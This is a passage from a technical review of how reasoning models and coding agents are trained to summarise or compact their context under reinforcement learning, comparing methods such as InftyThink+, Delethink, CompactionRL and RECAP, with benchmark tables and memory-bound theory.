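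In the original *InftyThink*, the summariser could read all the earlier segments. Yan and colleagues changed this because such a summary could contain facts that appear in neither the previous summary nor the current segment. The model being trained has only those two texts, so it might learn to make up details.

These examples teach the model the format of a summary, but little about when to summarize or what to keep. The cuts depend on token counts, so they rarely fall at a natural pause in the reasoning. The supervised loss measures only how well the model reproduces the example, not whether the summary leads to a correct answer. *InftyThink+* adds reinforcement learning so that training also accounts for whether the answer is correct.

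### Rewarding fewer rounds

The second stage uses GRPO on DeepScaleR, the same set of problems as the main Delethink experiment, with eight traces per problem. As in Delethink, all tokens in a trace share one advantage. The task reward is the usual 1 or 0 for the final answer. In some runs, Yan and colleagues multiply it by an efficiency reward,

$$R_{\text{eff}} = 1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{\varphi}\right)^2,$$

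where $n$ is the number of rounds used and $\varphi = 5$ is the maximum. A correct answer in one round earns 1. A correct answer in three rounds earns $1 - (2/5)^2 = 0.84$, and one in five rounds earns 0.36. Wrong answers still earn 0, so the model gains nothing by giving up early.

The shape of the penalty for extra rounds affected the results. Suppose that of eight attempts, five are correct after one round, one is correct after three rounds, and two are wrong. The three-round answer earns 0.84 against an average of 5.84/8 = 0.73, so training makes it more likely. With a linear penalty, $1 - (n-1)/\varphi$, it would earn 0.60 against an average of 0.70, so training would make that correct answer less likely. Yan and colleagues tried the linear penalty and a steeper logarithmic one. Under both, the model cut its rounds much faster and later lost accuracy. With the linear penalty, accuracy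 collapsed on all three maths tests near the end of training.

### Accuracy after training

The table gives accuracy in percent for R1-Distill 1.5B and Qwen3-4B-Base. All the rows before reinforcement learning show accuracy after supervised fine-tuning, which used ordinary traces for the append-only models and summary examples for the others.

| Model and environment | Stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | Tokens per answer, AIME 2024 |
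|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, append-only | Before RL | 26.67 | 24.48 | 29.40 | 17,100 |
| 1.5B, append-only | After RL | 38.75 | 31.04 | 29.81 | 18,300 |
| 1.5B, summaries | Before RL | 29.48 | 27.92 | 32.31 | 20,200 |
| 1.5B, summaries | After RL, task reward | 50.94 | 35.83 | 37.50 | 23,400 |
| 1.5B, summaries | After RL, both rewards | 43.96 | 32.92 | 35.46 | 13,100 |
| 4B, append-only | Before RL | 44.06 | 33.65 | 45.65 | 15,000 |
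| 4B, append-only | After RL | 50.31 | 38.31 | 47.02 | 17,200 |
| 4B, summaries | Before RL | 43.65 | 34.38 | 44.65 | 16,100 |
| 4B, summaries | After RL, task reward | 52.29 | 39.48 | 48.99 | 21,400 |
| 4B, summaries | After RL, both rewards | 49.06 | 36.77 | 48.17 | 13,500 |

The 1.5B model gained 21.46 points on AIME 2024 with summaries and 12.08 in the append-only environment. But the summary model could also write more tokens, up to 51,200 in training and about 80,000 in the tests, compared with 30,720 and about 32,000 for the append-only model. Some of the summary model's lead may come from longer reasoning.

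Longer thinking can't explain all of the improvement. With the efficiency reward, the summary model wrote fewer tokens on AIME 2024 than the append-only model but scored 5 points higher. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the append-only model and the summary model trained on the task reward both averaged about 8,200 tokens, but the summary model scored 67.70% and the append-only model scored 60.44%.

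The evidence for the 4B model is much weaker. It scored only 1 to 2 points higher with summaries, and it used more tokens. With 32 answers to each of 30 AIME problems, the standard error of the difference between two scores can reach 2.3 points. When the efficiency reward brought its token use below that of the append-only model, it scored lower on both AIME tests. The benefit also shrank with model size in the original *InftyThink*, where supervised training with summaries raised average accuracy by about 6 points for a 1.5B model and about 1 point for a 32B model.

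Part of the summary model's gain on GPQA-Diamond may have restored accuracy lost in the supervised stage. The model started reinforcement learning at 32.31% and finished at 37.50%. Before any further fine-tuning, R1-Distill 1.5B scored 33.9% in Aghajohari and colleagues' tests and 37.18% in the original *InftyThink*. This comparison is rough because the evaluation methods differed.

### Time per training step

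Training the 1.5B model took an average of 300 seconds per step in the append-only environment and 225 with summaries, a reduction of 25%. With the efficiency reward, the time fell to 175 seconds as the model learned to use fewer rounds. *InftyThink+* reports these numbers inconsistently. An appendix gives about 325 seconds for the append-only run, and the introduction gives a speedup of 18.2%, which doesn't match either append-only time.

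The saving depends on how many rounds the developer allows. With only the task reward, the model used on average about two rounds when the limit was three, three when it was five, and five to six when it was ten. Higher limits generally led to better accuracy on the AIME tests, but also to longer traces.

### What did reinforcement learning teach the model?

Yan and colleagues ran three tests to check whether the model had learned when to stop, what to write and how to continue. In the first, they interrupted the model after either 5,000 tokens or a random number between 3,000 and 6,000, and made it write a summary. In the second, they let the model choose where to stop but replaced its summaries with ones by Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which had written the summaries for the supervised stage. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024.

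| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Own stopping points, own summaries | 29.48% | 50.94% |
| Stops after 5,000 tokens | 28.44% | 48.44% |
| Stops at random | 28.54% | 47.92% |
| Summaries by another model | 32.40% | 48.42% |

Forced stops lowered accuracy by about 1 point before reinforcement learning and by 2.5 to 3 points after it. This may be because the model learned better timing, but it had also become accustomed to choosing its own stops, so any interruption might disrupt it. Either way, timing explains little of the improvement. With stops every 5,000 tokens, accuracy still rose by 20 points during training, compared with 21.5 when the model chose its own stops.

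The summary swap is more informative because its effect changed direction. The other model's summaries raised accuracy by 2.92 points before reinforcement learning and lowered it by 2.52 points afterwards. Neither difference is much larger than the sampling error, but the same reversal appears on AIME 2025 (a gain of 0.83 points, then a loss of 2.20) and on AMC23, another maths competition (a gain of 2.11, then a loss of 1.24).

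The model may have learned to write better summaries, as Yan and colleagues conclude, but training also changed the model that reads them. It spent 1,000 training steps continuing from text in its own style, so it might do worse with anyone else's summaries even if its own had not improved. Both changes are useful in practice, since the same model will write and read the summaries. But only better summaries could also help a person trying to follow the reasoning, or a developer who wants to pass the summaries to another model.

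In the third test, the original R1-Distill 1.5B continued from the trained model's summaries. It solved fewer problems than the trained model did, and later summaries helped it less than earlier ones. Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that the trained model had learned how to continue from a summary. But the trained model was also better at mathematics, which would also lead it to solve more problems. Later summaries could have helped less because of a selection effect, since a fourth summary exists only for problems that the model failed to finish in four rounds.

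A better test would give R1-Distill two summaries of the same reasoning, one by the model before reinforcement learning and one by the model after it. If R1-Distill solved more problems with the second, the summaries themselves would have improved.

### The direct comparison with Delethink

An appendix of *InftyThink+* plots its model's accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 during training alongside Delethink's. The summary model is more accurate throughout, with or without the efficiency reward. The Delethink curves come from Aghajohari and colleagues' paper, and the one for AIME 2024 stops after 700 steps.

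The two experiments used the same base model and problems, but much else differed, even though Yan and colleagues call this an "apples-to-apples comparison" and say the training configuration was the same too. The summary model first trained on the OpenThoughts traces in a supervised stage, while Aghajohari and colleagues started directly from R1-Distill. The summary model could write more than twice as many tokens per trace in training. Yan and colleagues sampled training answers at a temperature of 1.0, which gives more varied answers than the 0.6 used for Delethink. The append-only runs also suggest that the set-ups differed in some important way. Without a supervised stage, Yan and colleagues' append-only model collapsed in both attempts, while Aghajohari and colleagues' stayed stable for 1,000 steps.

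Larger token budgets close most of the gap between Delethink and the summary model. The summary model's final scores were 50.94% on AIME 2024 and 35.83% on AIME 2025. Delethink reached 49% on AIME 2024 after extra training with a 96K budget, and 35% on AIME 2025 when the 24K model could use 128K tokens. The summary model may still use tokens more efficiently, since it averaged 23,400 tokens on AIME 2024 while the 96K Delethink model averaged 36,000. But the two models came from different laboratories and were trained differently, so a difference of 1 or 2 points in accuracy doesn't show which method is more accurate.

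In the independent test in *Reasoning Cache*, summaries beat last tokens at every budget without any training, but the two methods didn't allow the same number of attempts. Delethink stops at the first answer. In *Reasoning Cache*, the model normally writes a full answer in every round, summarises it, and then checks it or tries another approach, so it gets up to twelve attempts. Another baseline in the paper helps separate the effect of repeated attempts from the effect of summaries. It lets the model revise its answer the same number of times, but shows it the whole previous attempt instead of a summary. On the November 2025 HMMT, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 39.8% with a single attempt, 50.0% with revisions based on the full text, and 56.7% with summaries. About 10 of the 17 points therefore came from trying again, and about 7 from replacing the full text with a summary. The model in *InftyThink+*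 doesn't benefit from repeated attempts, because its trace ends at the first answer.

A fair test would use the same model, supervised training, problems and token limits in every run, and change only what survives a reset.

### When should each carryover work better?

The two rules reward different habits.

| | Keeping the last tokens | Writing a summary |
|---|---|---|
| When a reset happens | At a fixed length | When the model closes a summary |
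| What survives | The newest text, word for word | Whatever the model put in the summary |
| What the model has to learn | To repeat important results often enough | To choose a stopping point, select what matters, and continue from a description of its work |
| What is likely to go missing | Results from long ago | Details that seemed unimportant |

Summaries should work better than Delethink when a few early results matter for a long time. Under Delethink, the model in the earlier example had to keep restating that an unknown number was even. With summaries, one short line per round is enough, and the model always has a chance to write it just before the deletion.

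Keeping the last tokens should work better than a summary when the next step depends on exact recent text, such as a half-simplified expression with a dozen terms. It also suits a model that has never practised summarising. *Reasoning Cache* predicts that summaries will work poorly on problems that require trying many possibilities, because the model needs a list of what it has already tried, and a list doesn't compress well. Keeping the last tokens would also lose the early part of such a list, unless the model kept rewriting it.

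Summarising too often can also reduce accuracy. In *Reasoning Cache*, cutting each round from 16,000 tokens to 8,000 hardly changed accuracy, but accuracy dropped substantially at 4,000 because the summaries recorded so little progress that the model tended to start again. Detail also mattered, and summaries of two or more paragraphs gave the best results.

Summaries can also make mistakes more persuasive. One problem in *Reasoning Cache* asks for the side length of a square that has a corner on a side of a larger square, whose sides have length 1. The model fails to find a valid configuration, but its summary gives the answer as $\sqrt{2}$ on the grounds that similar problems have such answers. This can't be right, because the smaller square's side lies along a side of length 1. The summary also gives wrong coordinates for another corner, and the model derives the same coordinates again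 in the next round. The raw text might have contained the same mistake, but it would also have shown the working that led to it. Wrong drafts in the prompt lowered accuracy substantially in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, and a confident summary of a wrong attempt could do similar harm.

### Other carryovers that models learn to write

The same idea works for text that the model reads. *MemAgent* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about documents too long for its context window. The model reads the document in pieces and keeps a fixed-length memory, which it rewrites after each piece. The memory consists of ordinary tokens, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for a correct final answer. Computation grows in proportion to the document's length. This task differs from summarising its own reasoning because the facts the model needs are already in the document, and it only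 has to recognise and keep them.

*ReSum* (2026) trains models to summarise their own reasoning periodically, and reports accuracy gains of 4% with traces 18.6% shorter. During training, it branches each trace at points where the model began a summary unprompted and at points where the software forced one.

Agents that use tools fill their context windows quickly, so most of the software that runs them already asks the model for a summary when the window is nearly full. Developers call this compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report that Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, includes these summaries when it trains its Composer model with reinforcement learning. They also describe Context-Folding, in which the agent starts a separate branch for a subtask and replaces the branch's steps with a summary when the subtask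 is done. The agent keeps the full text of its main line of work.

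## How can a reward at the end teach a model to write a useful summary?

In *InftyThink+*, all tokens in a trace, including those in the summaries, get the same advantage. Training therefore penalises a good summary if a later mistake leads to a wrong answer, and rewards a bad one if the model still happens to reach the right answer.

Suppose a coding agent has traced a bug to one file when its context fills up. Summary A names the file, while summary B records only that the bug is still there. The agent then continues the task four times from each summary.

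| Summary | Four continuations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A, names the file | Success, success, failure, success | 0.75 |
| B, leaves it out | Failure, failure, success, failure | 0.25 |

With GRPO, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. Summary A averages +0.5 over its four continuations and B averages −0.5, so A correctly ranks above B.

But ordinary training follows each summary with only one continuation, so the shared reward, though right on average, carries little information about any one summary. If A leads to success 75% of the time and B 25%, A scores higher with probability 9/16, they tie with probability 6/16, and B scores higher with probability 1/16. Real summaries usually differ by less. If the rates were 52.5% and 47.5%, it would take about 800 continuations of each summary to bring the standard error of the measured difference down to half the true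 difference.

### Sharing the final reward

Giving every token the same final reward can still teach a model to write useful summaries if training averages over enough traces. *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces SUPO, a method for agents that use tools. When the context reaches a set length, the environment prompts the model for a summary, and the next state is the original prompt plus that summary. As in Delethink, the policy gradient is a sum over chunks, and the same final reward multiplies every term, including those for the summary tokens.

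SUPO beat baselines with the same or a longer working context by 3.2 percentage points on CodeGym, a set of synthetic function-calling tasks. It beat them by 14.0 points on BrowseComp-Plus, where an agent answers hard questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. These gains don't measure how much the summaries improved, because summarizing also lets the agent keep working after its first context is full.

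In *AutoCompact*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also share the final reward, but let the agent choose when to summarise. Their base model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely summarised early, even when the prompt gave it rules for when to do so. They therefore first trained it with supervision on 1,052 traces in which a stronger model had corrected the timing, the summaries and the actions that followed. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source projects, the supervised stage raised the score from 30.4% to 32.2%, and GRPO then raised it to 39.6%. They had no GRPO run without summarisation for comparison, so much of the last gain could come from better coding rather than better summarising.

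### Sampling several continuations

A more direct method is to continue several times from the same summary and average the rewards. VinePPO does this for steps in a mathematical solution. *ContextPilot* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that delete, summarise and take notes on parts of their own context. It scores each edit by the average reward of all sampled traces that include it, which in the toy case would give 0.75 to summary A and 0.25 to summary B.

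To limit the extra sampling, training begins with eight complete attempts per question, then branches at the edits that changed the length of the context most or left the model most uncertain about its next tokens. An edit with only one continuation still gets that continuation's reward.

To test the scoring rule separately, they also kept the branching unchanged and replaced only the shared reward with these averages. This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 0.8, 1.3, 2.9 and 3.1 points on four tests of long-context question answering. Scores varied by about one point between evaluation runs, so only the two larger gains are clearly larger than the noise.

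### CompactionRL

In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) first measured how much summaries matter to a coding agent. They kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 50.5% with its own summaries, 55.5% with summaries from Qwen3.5-27B, and 49.0% with summaries from Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Their method trains one model to act and to summarise. When fewer than 10,240 tokens of context remain, the model writes a summary. Its new context contains the summary and the last two turns word for word. This can happen up to three times in a trace.

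Training uses PPO with one attempt per task. GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group, and compaction makes running times vary more. The objective to maximise is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal M|} \sum_{(s,i) \in \mathcal M} \min\Big( \rho_{s,i} \hat A_{s,i},\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{s,i}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_{s,i} \Big).$$

Here $\mathcal M$ contains every token the model wrote in the batch, in both actions and summaries. The software splits a trace into segments, each of which is either a stretch of actions or one summary, and $(s,i)$ is token $i$ of segment $s$. $\rho$ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and $\hat A$ is the token's advantage.

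Averaging over tokens keeps the weights of different traces even. A trace with three compactions has seven segments (four stretches of actions and three summaries), so averaging over segments would give it seven times the weight of a trace with no compactions. When Li and colleagues removed the token average, GLM-4.5-Air scored 60.0% on SWE-bench Verified, almost the same as its 59.8% before reinforcement learning.

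The advantage comes from PPO's critic. Li and colleagues calculate a local advantage $A^{\text{loc}}$ as if the final reward arrived at the end of each segment, then shrink it:

$$\hat A_{s,i} = (\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}} A^{\text{loc}}_{s,i},$$

where $N_{>s}$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in later segments. They set $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 1 - 1/(1.5\,l)$, where $l$ is the response length. If $l$ covers the whole trace, a summary with half the trace still to come keeps about 72% of its local advantage.

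This correction makes early summaries count for less, but it doesn't separate the quality of a summary from what the agent does afterwards. In the toy case, suppose the model writes A and B equally often, so the critic's estimate before the summary is 0.5. If the agent writes A and then blunders, the advantage at the start of the summary is about 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 before the correction shrinks it. Subtracting the critic's estimate before the summary from its estimate right after it would give 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.25, whatever the agent did later. Li and colleagues call their correction an approximation, which they chose so that the software can process segments in parallel. With $\lambda$ so close to 1, an exact calculation would still depend mostly on the final reward.

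The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with compaction on. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 command-line tasks. GLM-4.5-Air had first been trained on traces from a stronger model.

| Model and training | SWE-bench Verified (200 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, before RL | 50.5 | 13.5 |
| RL without compaction | 48.2 | 12.4 |
| CompactionRL, no training on summary tokens | 54.5 | 12.4 |
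| CompactionRL | 56.0 | 20.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, before RL | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| RL without compaction | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| CompactionRL, no training on summary tokens | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| CompactionRL | 66.4 | 26.2 |

On SWE-bench Verified, most of the gain came without training on summary tokens, so the models mainly learned to work from compacted contexts. Training on those tokens added 1.5 and 1.9 points, or three to four tasks out of 200. On Terminal-Bench, it added 7.8 and 4.5 points, nearly all of the improvement.

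GLM-4.5-Air's summaries also grew longer and more detailed when training included them, and shorter when it did not. A language model acting as judge rated CompactionRL's summaries 3.52 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.30 for those of the model trained without compaction. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.02 to 0.42. In one trace, the model trained without compaction recorded an old database failure as current even though a later test run had passed, and the agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed.

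CompactionRL's summaries also seem to contain most of what the agent needs. When Li and colleagues stopped carrying over the last two turns, GLM-4.5-Air's score on SWE-bench Verified fell only from 66.4% to 66.0%.

### RECAP

*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) adds a signal that doesn't depend on whether the task succeeds. It assumes that an agent given a good summary should behave as it would have with the full history.

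After a compaction, the agent continues from the compacted context $\tilde h$ until the next compaction or the end of the task. The software then runs the same model over the same continuation, but with the original history $h$ in front of it. For each token, it compares the two probabilities. Jiang and colleagues call the total difference the behaviour distortion of summary $m$:

$$D(m) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big( \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde h, c_j) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h, c_j) \big) \Big],$$

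where $c_j$ is the text between the compaction and token $j$. KL is the average difference in log-probability, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same.

For example, suppose a summary omits that the agent has already checked a configuration file. Treat opening the file as a single token, with a probability of 0.5 given the summary and 0.05 given the full history. If the agent opens it, the estimated difference is $\ln(0.5/0.05) \approx 2.3$. This has two effects on training:

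- The summary's reward is minus the average difference over the whole continuation. The training code subtracts the average reward of other summaries written at the same point in attempts at the same task.
- Each later token gets its own advantage, $\ln \pi_\theta(a_j \mid h, c_j) - \ln \pi_\theta(a_j \mid \tilde h, c_j)$, divided by the number of tokens in the continuation. Opening the file again gets −2.3 before that division, so the model learns to act from the summary more as it would from the full history.

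The code multiplies both signals by a small weight and adds them to GRPO's advantage for the final reward.

In the toy case, summary A would receive little penalty for a blunder that the model would also have made with the full history. Summary B would receive a penalty if it made the agent search for the file again, even if the agent then fixed the bug.

The method needs no extra attempts or tool use, and Jiang and colleagues report that training time stays roughly the same. But it needs an additional pass over each continuation with the old history attached, so the text in that pass can be nearly twice as long as the working context.

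They trained Qwen3.5-4B with a 32,000-token context and up to three compactions. The table gives percent accuracy on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions and all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

| Training | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 40.7 | 45.8 |
| GRPO, shared final reward | 58.2 | 46.8 |
| Plus the signal for summaries | 56.7 | 47.9 |
| Plus the signal for later tokens | 60.3 | 47.1 |
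| RECAP, both signals | 62.8 | 51.1 |
| GRPO with 128,000 tokens, no compaction | 63.8 | 55.5 |

By itself, the signal for summaries helped little and made the summaries on BrowseComp-Plus over 50% longer. It was useful only when the model also learned to continue from the summaries. The experiments in *InftyThink+* are consistent with this, since training changed how the model read summaries as well as how it wrote them.

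The gain on SWE-bench Verified depends on the weight of the new signals. Jiang and colleagues chose a weight of 0.03 using a separate set of 100 problems, and that model scored 51.1%. Weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 gave scores of 46.3%, 46.5% and 49.8%, and the first two were no better than plain GRPO. The fall and then rise in accuracy as the weight increases has no obvious explanation, though differences between training runs may explain part of it. On BrowseComp-Plus, all four weights beat GRPO.

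RECAP's definition also gives it two limits. Each summary gets a signal only from the text before the next compaction. If the first summary omits a fact that the agent doesn't need until after the second compaction, only the final reward can penalise the omission. The method also treats the full history as a good guide, but Cheng and colleagues found that wrong solutions in the context often make a model's next attempt worse. A summary that drops a misleading attempt could therefore improve the agent's behaviour and still increase the distortion. This was probably a minor problem here, because before reinforcement learning the model did better on both tests with its full history than with compaction.

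### How much better than plain sharing?

Both papers include a baseline that gives the same final reward to every token.

| Method and model | Test | Shared reward | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompactionRL, GLM-4.5-Air | SWE-bench Verified (200 tasks) | 61.8% | 66.4% |
| CompactionRL, GLM-4.5-Air | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 21.3% | 26.2% |
| RECAP, Qwen3.5-4B | BrowseComp-Plus | 58.2% | 62.8% |
| RECAP, Qwen3.5-4B | SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 51.1% |

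The gains are all between 4 and 5 points but have different causes. RECAP adds a separate measure of each summary to GRPO. CompactionRL replaces GRPO with PPO and changes how credit passes between segments. Removing only the shrinking factor lowered CompactionRL's scores to 63.0% and 22.5%, so the factor seems to account for much of the lead over SUPO. CompactionRL also used 1,472 GPU-hours, slightly fewer than the SUPO baseline's 1,600.

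Each method's developers ran these comparisons themselves. Zhang and colleagues tested CompactionRL on Qwen3-Coder-30B, forcing compaction at 16,000 tokens. The trained model solved 32.7% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 28.8% for the untrained model with compaction and 30.4% for the untrained model with its full history. Training therefore helped this model too, although 1.6 of the 3.9 points gained only made up for what compaction had lost.

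A summary can also help assign credit to the actions before it. In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the model cites the earlier turns that mattered most whenever it summarises. Training gives more weight to cited turns in successful attempts, unless failed attempts cite similar turns. On BrowseComp-Plus, this beat the strongest alternative by 8.5 points with Qwen3-8B and 5.6 with Qwen3-32B. The alternatives included SUPO and *ECHO* (2026), which carries over selected past turns instead of a summary and directs credit to them. But Self-Credit also gives extra weight to every summary in a successful attempt, so it can further increase the reward for a bad summary when the attempt succeeds by luck.

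### What developers train and what they add at run time

An agent's software can prompt any model for a summary, even one trained without compaction, but the effect is hard to predict. In tests of two models that had gone through reinforcement learning without compaction, turning it on at test time lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's score on SWE-bench Verified from 52.5% to 48.2% but raised GLM-4.5-Air's from 58.3% to 62.5%.

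Cursor's Composer models do train with compaction. *Training Composer for longer horizons* (Cassano and Rush, 2026) describes a loop much like SUPO's. When the context reaches a fixed length, the software asks Composer to summarise it, and Composer thinks about what to keep before writing the summary. Along with the summary, the new context contains the current plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries. Delethink leaves out that number. All tokens in the trace get the final reward.

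Cassano and Rush compared self-summarisation with a carefully written summarisation prompt on hard software tasks. That prompt was thousands of tokens long and produced compacted contexts averaging over 5,000 tokens. Composer's prompt was little more than a request to summarise, and its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens. They report that self-summarisation halved the error from compaction, whether the context was compacted at 40,000 or 80,000 tokens. If the baseline used the same trained model, the comparison may have put the baseline at a disadvantage, because Composer had been trained with its own summaries and the baseline's format was unfamiliar.

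Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) dates the technique to Composer 1.5. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor has since released Composer 2.5, which scored 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Composer 2 scored 61.3%, but Cursor updates the benchmark regularly.

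Li and colleagues report that CompactionRL is part of the training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. They give no scores for that model with and without the method, so the evidence that it helps comes from the two smaller models.

OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (November 2025) makes a similar claim about training, calling the programming model OpenAI's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction. The phrase means that compaction was part of training, but it does not specify whether rewards reached the summary tokens. The model is also now a year old, so the claim is weak evidence about how OpenAI trains its current models.

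For other systems, the clearest evidence concerns compaction at run time. Salle and colleagues describe a comparison, for DeepSeek-V3.2, of compaction strategies that let the model use more test-time compute than one context window allows. Moonshot compared compaction for Kimi K2.5 with dividing the work among several agents. These comparisons don't establish that either developer rewarded the summaries during training. Anthropic offers compaction through its API, along with an option to clear old tool results. The company says that clearing these results improved performance on an internal search evaluation by 29% without any summary.

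## What can a bounded state not carry?

Every carryover described so far has a maximum length, which limits how much information can survive a reset. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^m$ different texts of $m$ tokens, so a text of that length carries at most

$$\log_2 V^m = m \log_2 V$$

bits. With 4,096 tokens, as in Delethink's main experiment, and a vocabulary of about 152,000, this comes to 4,096 × 17.2, or about 70,000 bits. A 9-kilobyte file holds as much.

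Ordinary text carries far less, because only a few tokens can plausibly follow any passage. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* estimates that there are roughly $V b^{m-1}$ realistic contexts, where $b$ is the typical number of plausible next tokens. If $b$ is 8, each token after the first adds 3 bits, and 4,096 tokens carry about 12,300 bits.

If a state carries $B$ bits and more than $2^B$ situations each need a different response, at least two of them must share a state, so the model can't tell those situations apart. On a maths problem, though, the prompt is kept through every reset, so deleting earlier reasoning loses no information about the problem, but the model may have to redo the work.

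### Repeated states

A limit on length also makes the number of possible states finite. A model that always picks the most likely token is deterministic, so once a state repeats, the model loops forever unless the environment stops it. Under Delethink, the loop begins as soon as the text kept at one reset matches the text kept at an earlier one.

An append-only state can't repeat, because every token makes it longer. A counter in the prompt, such as Cursor's count of earlier summaries, also prevents exact repetition, and counting to $n$ takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits.

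Random sampling lets a model leave a loop, but leaving may take a long time. Zekri and colleagues trained a toy model with 14 states and measured how many steps it took for the starting state to stop mattering. It took about 30 steps at a sampling temperature of 2 and 300 at 1, while at 0.2 the starting state still mattered after a million steps.

### Memory matters more than the number of steps

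A small memory can support a very long computation. Suppose a program has to find out whether some of 40 numbers add up to a target. It can go through all $2^{40}$ combinations, about a trillion, while remembering only which one it has reached and the current sum. It can finish much faster if it splits the numbers into two halves of 20, stores the million or so sums from one half, and checks whether any sum from the other half can be added to a stored sum to reach the target. A program whose state is too small to hold those sums can still solve the problem, but only by the slow method.

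Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, prove a general result of this kind for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models:

$$\mathsf{WINDOW}[s(n)] = \mathsf{SPACE}[s(n)] \quad \text{for } s(n) \ge n.$$

The left side is the set of yes-or-no problems that a fixed-size transformer can solve with a context window proportional to $s(n)$, where $n$ is the input length. The right side is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, can solve with memory proportional to $s(n)$. The transformer may write any number of reasoning tokens. Earlier proofs needed a window that grew with the number of steps.

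A computation can need far less memory than its number of steps suggests. Li and Wang cite a 2025 theorem by Williams, which shows that a Turing machine can carry out any computation of $t$ steps with memory of order $\sqrt{t \log t}$. For a million steps, that is a few thousand symbols, up to a constant factor. The theorem doesn't limit time, so the low-memory version may take far longer.

*Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) gives an example of a task that needs very little memory. A program can check whether a path connects two points in a network by walking through the network at random and storing only its current position. In a network of a million points, that position takes 20 bits. If the program can look up whether any two points are directly linked, it doesn't need the network in its context.

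Other problems seem to need more memory. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (Zhang, 2026) studies models that reread the prompt many times and carry a small block of internal numbers from each pass to the next. If the prompt has length $n$, the block has $M$ bits and the model makes $T$ passes, a program with memory of order $M + \log n + \log T$ can do everything the model can. Extra passes therefore add almost no memory. Delethink carries text, but it also rereads the prompt and carries a fixed amount, so the same reasoning should apply.

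Zhang also tested small trained models. Each of 16 cells pointed to another cell, and the model had to follow up to eight chains of pointers at once. When it had fewer memory slots than chains, average accuracy was 4%. A control model that stored information for every cell was almost always right. The model with too few slots failed to learn a compact encoding, but one may exist, since each slot had room for the positions of several chains. Some training runs failed even with enough slots.

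### Can deleted text come back?

*Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) keeps the transformer and its window fixed and changes only the rule that manages the context. If the model summarises its text each time the window fills, the whole system has a constant amount of memory, so it cannot check whether two strings of arbitrary length are identical.

The proof uses the counting argument. After the first string, the model has only a summary of $B$ bits. There are more than $2^B$ possible strings, so two different strings $x$ and $x'$ must produce the same summary. If the second string is $x$, the model gives the same answer whether the first was $x$ or $x'$, and one of those answers is wrong. The same kind of argument shows that the model cannot check palindromes or sums of arbitrary length.

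When the input is longer than the window, summaries replace parts of the prompt. Delethink and InftyThink+ avoid this problem by keeping the whole prompt in every chunk, which works as long as the prompt fits. With a large window, the limit also matters only for very long inputs. For example, two strings of 1,000 tokens are easy to compare if both fit in the window.

The result changes when text can return to the window. Cui and colleagues describe a queue in which the model reads from the front and writes at the back, so it later reads the tokens it wrote. With this queue, a fixed model has memory proportional to the length of its input, even if its window holds only two tokens. Memory that the model can read and write freely would in principle let it run any program. A coding agent can use its files as this kind of memory, which is one reason to expect that deleting context harms it less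 than a model that has only its context.

### Deleting finished work

*PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) deletes the working of each subproblem once the model has solved it, whereas Delethink deletes the oldest text. The model writes a marker to open a subproblem, then its working, a separator, the result and a closing marker. The software then removes the working and the markers, leaving everything before the opening marker unchanged, followed by the result.

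Subproblems can contain other subproblems, just as one function in a program can call another. To test a logical formula, for example, the model can set the first variable to true and work through everything that follows. If that fails, the context keeps only the result "false", and the model tries the other value. The context holds the current path through the search tree but not the finished branches.

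Yang and colleagues prove that for any Turing machine there is a fixed transformer that computes the same output under this rule. If the machine takes $T$ steps and uses $S$ cells of memory, the transformer writes $O(T)$ tokens and its context never exceeds $O(S)$ tokens. An append-only chain also needs $O(T)$ tokens, but it keeps them all in context.

The proof depends on when the model deletes old tokens. Suppose a full description of the machine's memory takes 1,000 tokens. If the model rewrote it after every step, each step would take about 1,001 tokens. Instead, the model writes 1,000 steps after the description, writes a new description, and deletes everything before it. Each step takes two tokens on average, and the context peaks at about 3,000 tokens.

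The theorem has some important conditions:

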